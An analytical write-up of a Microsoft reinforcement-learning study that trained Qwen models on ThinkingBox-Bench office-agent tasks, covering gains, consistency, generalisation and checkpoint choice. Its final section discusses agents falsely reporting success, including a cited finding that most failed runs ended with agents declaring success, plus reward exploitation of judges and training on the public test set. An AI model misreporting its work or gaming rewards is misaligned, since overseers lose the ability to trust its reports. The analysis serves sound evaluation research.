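The two smaller training runs used hard and medium tasks, which would be those passed in one to four of eight attempts. The main run also used easy tasks, so it would have kept every task with one to seven passes. For that run, the team also had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks to check that they were solvable. If a model never passes a task, the task may be too hard for it or may have a faulty golden state. A second model's success helps rule out a faulty golden state.

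### The three runs

In the main run, Microsoft adjusted all 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set added to them. Li and colleagues give these settings:

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training changed | All parameters | LoRA | LoRA |
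| Training tasks | 187 | 168 | 157 |
| Groups per step, with 8 attempts each | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| H100 GPUs | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Checkpoint used | 50 | 20 | 26 |
| Score before (pass@1) | 51.70% | 32.94% | 5.65% |
| Score after (pass@1) | 60.78% | 53.17% | 13.33% |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from a particular point in training. By checkpoint 50, the main run had scheduled 900 groups, or 7,200 attempts, which is fewer than the 10,140 trials in one ThinkingBox-Bench evaluation. NVIDIA generated about 1.2 million attempts to train its Nemotron 3 Super model. On average, each of the 187 tasks in the main run came up about five times. The actual number of attempts was higher than scheduled because the main run replaced any group whose attempts all had the same result. The LoRA runs did not replace these groups.

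Qwen3.8-27B's gain of nine points is about four times its standard error, so the choice of benchmark tasks is very unlikely to explain it. The trained model now scores 2.5 points above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%, but that lead could be due to chance. Astra passes 231 tasks in all 20 trials, while the trained model passes 107.

The training post that Microsoft and Hugging Face published in October also compares the trained model with Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't in the paper. In the table as PyTorchKR reproduces it, Opus 5.5 passes 67.16% of its trials and Claude Opus 5 passes 66.50%. The two models each pass 241 tasks every time.

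The gains varied widely between companies. These are the changes in percentage points, calculated from the scores and failure rates that Li and colleagues publish:

| Company | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | +3.9 | +28.1 | +22.0 |
| Car insurance | +8.6 | +30.9 | +4.0 |
| Hotel booking | +9.3 | +9.1 | +10.7 |
| Bank IT | +14.5 | +8.7 | +1.2 |
| Consulting IT/HR | +8.8 | +25.3 | +1.0 |

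Qwen3.6-27B gained more than twice as many points as Qwen3.8-27B, but this doesn't show that LoRA is the better method, because Qwen3.6-27B started almost 19 points lower and had more common mistakes left to correct. It still ended about eight points behind, close to Qwen3.8-27B's score before training. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model and tasks.

Qwen3.5-9B improved mainly at the retailer and the hotel company, and still fails more than 95% of its trials at the other three. A model this weak rarely passes difficult tasks, so most of its groups on them would have no success to learn from. Microsoft left those tasks out of the training pool, which saves computing time but gives the model no direct practice on them.

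### More repeatable success, but no wider reach

The main run made Qwen3.8-27B much more consistent. PyTorchKR gives the counts from the October post, which Microsoft calculated from the same trials as the scores in the paper:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trials passed, out of 10,140 | 5,242 | 6,163 |
| Tasks passed in all 20 trials | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed in some trials | 415 | 339 |
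| Tasks passed in no trial | 54 | 61 |

The number of tasks the model passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. This drop is too small to show that the model lost any ability, since a model with a 5% success rate on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing all 20 trials. But there is also no sign that it learned to complete many tasks it couldn't complete before. Training mostly made it succeed more often on tasks it could already complete.

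In the room change, for example, the model left the booking unchanged in a quarter of its trials before training and in all of them afterward.

According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft calls this pattern "sharpening" and suggests that the model came to favor reliable routes and lost some rarer ones. The October post cites a similar finding from a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with checkable rewards did better than their original versions when each had a few attempts, but the original versions did better with many.

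Other work suggests that this limit isn't fixed. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), which presents a library of puzzles and mathematical problems for reinforcement learning, reports improvements even on tasks the model had failed before training. Surge AI reports that a trained Qwen3.5 model solved 16.5% of the office tasks in Toolathlon, a test of tool use, on the first attempt, while the original solved none. But Surge AI first trained its model on examples of good work, which can teach a model methods it would never have found on its own, whereas Microsoft's main run used only the model's own attempts.

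Sharpening may be the more useful kind of improvement for a company, because an agent that handles a refund correctly every time is worth more than one that sometimes manages an unusual request. But sharpening also limits what further training of this kind can do. As tasks become fully reliable, more groups pass in all eight attempts, while the tasks the model never passes still produce no successes, so fewer groups have a mix of passes and failures to learn from.

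Running the untrained model at a lower temperature might also have produced part of the gain in consistency. Li and colleagues don't report testing this. The test would take one extra run of the benchmark and show how much of the added consistency required training.

### Whether the gain extends to other work

None of the training tasks are among the 507 in the benchmark, so the model can't have memorized the benchmark's answers from them. But the tasks could still be very similar. If some of the training tasks took place at TechHome Direct, the model may have trained with the same 945-word policy and 33 tools used in the test.

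Microsoft has given contradictory descriptions of how the benchmark tasks relate to the training tasks. According to PyTorchKR, the October post calls the benchmark an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its tasks come from different fields of work than the training tasks. But when the post linked to the code repository, the notes there described new tasks in the same fields and explicitly made no out-of-distribution claim.

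Nobody outside the project can settle the matter, because Microsoft hasn't published the 187 tasks. The repository has only 39 public examples, which let developers check that the software works. The gains at each company don't settle it either, because Qwen3.8-27B improved most at the bank, where Qwen3.6-27B improved least, and the two models trained on different selections of tasks. Until Microsoft publishes the tasks, the more modest description is safer.

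How much this matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants a better agent for its own help desk would train it on its own policies and tools, so it needs the agent to improve on new tasks in the same setting. Such improvement is much weaker evidence that the model has become better at office work in general.

A stronger test would train the model on four of the companies and test it on the fifth. The forum post *the true test dataset for a generalised task* illustrates why with SCAN, a 2018 test of simple language commands. Models did very well when the test commands were a random sample, but failed badly on longer commands and new combinations of verbs.

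Another option is to test the trained model on other benchmarks, as RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) did. The company trained the same Qwen3.8-27B on 1,200 long tasks, using 144 GPUs for 18 days, and reported higher scores on all seven outside benchmarks. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long command-line tasks, where the score rose from 5.6% to 12.0%. The other six gains ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 points. Microsoft's training was much smaller, so it might not produce similar gains, but τ²-bench would be an obvious benchmark to try.

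GPT-5 Chat played the user during training, while GPT-5.4-mini plays the user in the benchmark. The improvement carried over despite this change, which suggests that the model learned more than the quirks of its training setup.

Li and colleagues list checkpoints 50, 20 and 26 as the "best" without explaining how they chose them. If they picked the checkpoints with the highest ThinkingBox-Bench scores, they used the same benchmark to select the models and to test them, so the published scores are somewhat too high.

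Any effect of checkpoint selection on the main run is probably small. Jaloza, Kundu and Milletari also describe the training as 50 steps long, so checkpoint 50 may be the last one. Even if they tested ten equally good checkpoints on the full benchmark and kept the highest score, chance would add less than one point on average. Selection could add more if some checkpoints suited these particular tasks better than others, but it is unlikely to account for a nine-point gain, let alone Qwen3.6-27B's 20-point gain.

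### What the reward leaves out

On most of the benchmark's tasks, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's final message. If the training tasks are checked the same way, an agent that does the work but misreports it gets the full reward. GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so it would make the false message more likely along with the correct tool calls.

Failures have the same problem. An agent that admits it couldn't complete a request and one that falsely reports success both get zero, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the honest answer. Training doesn't directly reward lying either, so the likelier risk is that the accuracy of the model's messages drifts without anyone noticing. Developers can limit drift with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Microsoft switched this penalty off for both 27-billion-parameter models.

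False reports are common in other settings. Turing, a company that supplies training data, examined failed runs on Terminal-Bench 3 and found that 65.4% ended with the agent running its own checks, concluding that they had passed and declaring success. No published study appears to have tested whether rewards based on final records cause false reports, and Turing's finding doesn't show that they do. Microsoft could start testing this with its existing trials, by comparing a few hundred closing messages from before and after training with the records each agent left.

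A reward can also cover the final message. Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service called Tinker, documents a setup in which a language model judges each attempt against a list of criteria. The judge sees the files the agent changed and its final answer, and the reward is the share of criteria met. This would discourage false reports if one of the criteria covers them. But the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which can't happen with an exact comparison of records because it doesn't use a judge.

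With partial credit, a model can learn something even from a group of attempts in which none fully succeeds, which might have helped Qwen3.5-9B. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score attempts and rewarded the fraction of essential steps completed. After training on 3,000 examples, Qwen2.5-14B's pass rate on the MCP Atlas test rose from 7.7% to 17.3%, with a pass defined as meeting at least three quarters of the criteria. But an agent that refunded a customer without approval and did everything else correctly would still earn most of the reward.

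Li and colleagues point out that ThinkingBox's separate checks could also provide partial rewards. This would change little on most tasks, because their only check is the comparison of records. To give partial rewards on those tasks, developers would have to split the comparison into smaller parts and decide how much reward to give for each part.

Mistakes in the golden states are more serious in training than in testing, where a wrong golden state makes the agent lose one task. An agent trained on a wrong golden state learns to repeat the mistake, and with only 187 tasks, each one has a noticeable influence. Thinking Machines had experts verify its training examples for database queries because wrong answers could "poison" the training, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*. Microsoft's check with GPT-5.4 wouldn't catch a golden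 state that an agent can reach but the policy doesn't support.

Like the benchmark, the reward can miss actions taken in the wrong order, such as cancelling a booking before asking for the guest's consent. Training could turn an occasional lapse of this kind into a habit, and the agent's ThinkingBox-Bench score wouldn't reveal it.

Publishing the 507 tasks also lets developers train on the test itself. OpenEnv's documentation describes its ThinkingBox adapter as "currently designed for evaluation only", but the benchmark's code and golden states have been public on GitHub, where anyone could copy them. A model trained on those tasks could score very high without becoming more dependable on new requests. Microsoft could guard against this by keeping a second set of tasks private and using it to check unusually high scores.
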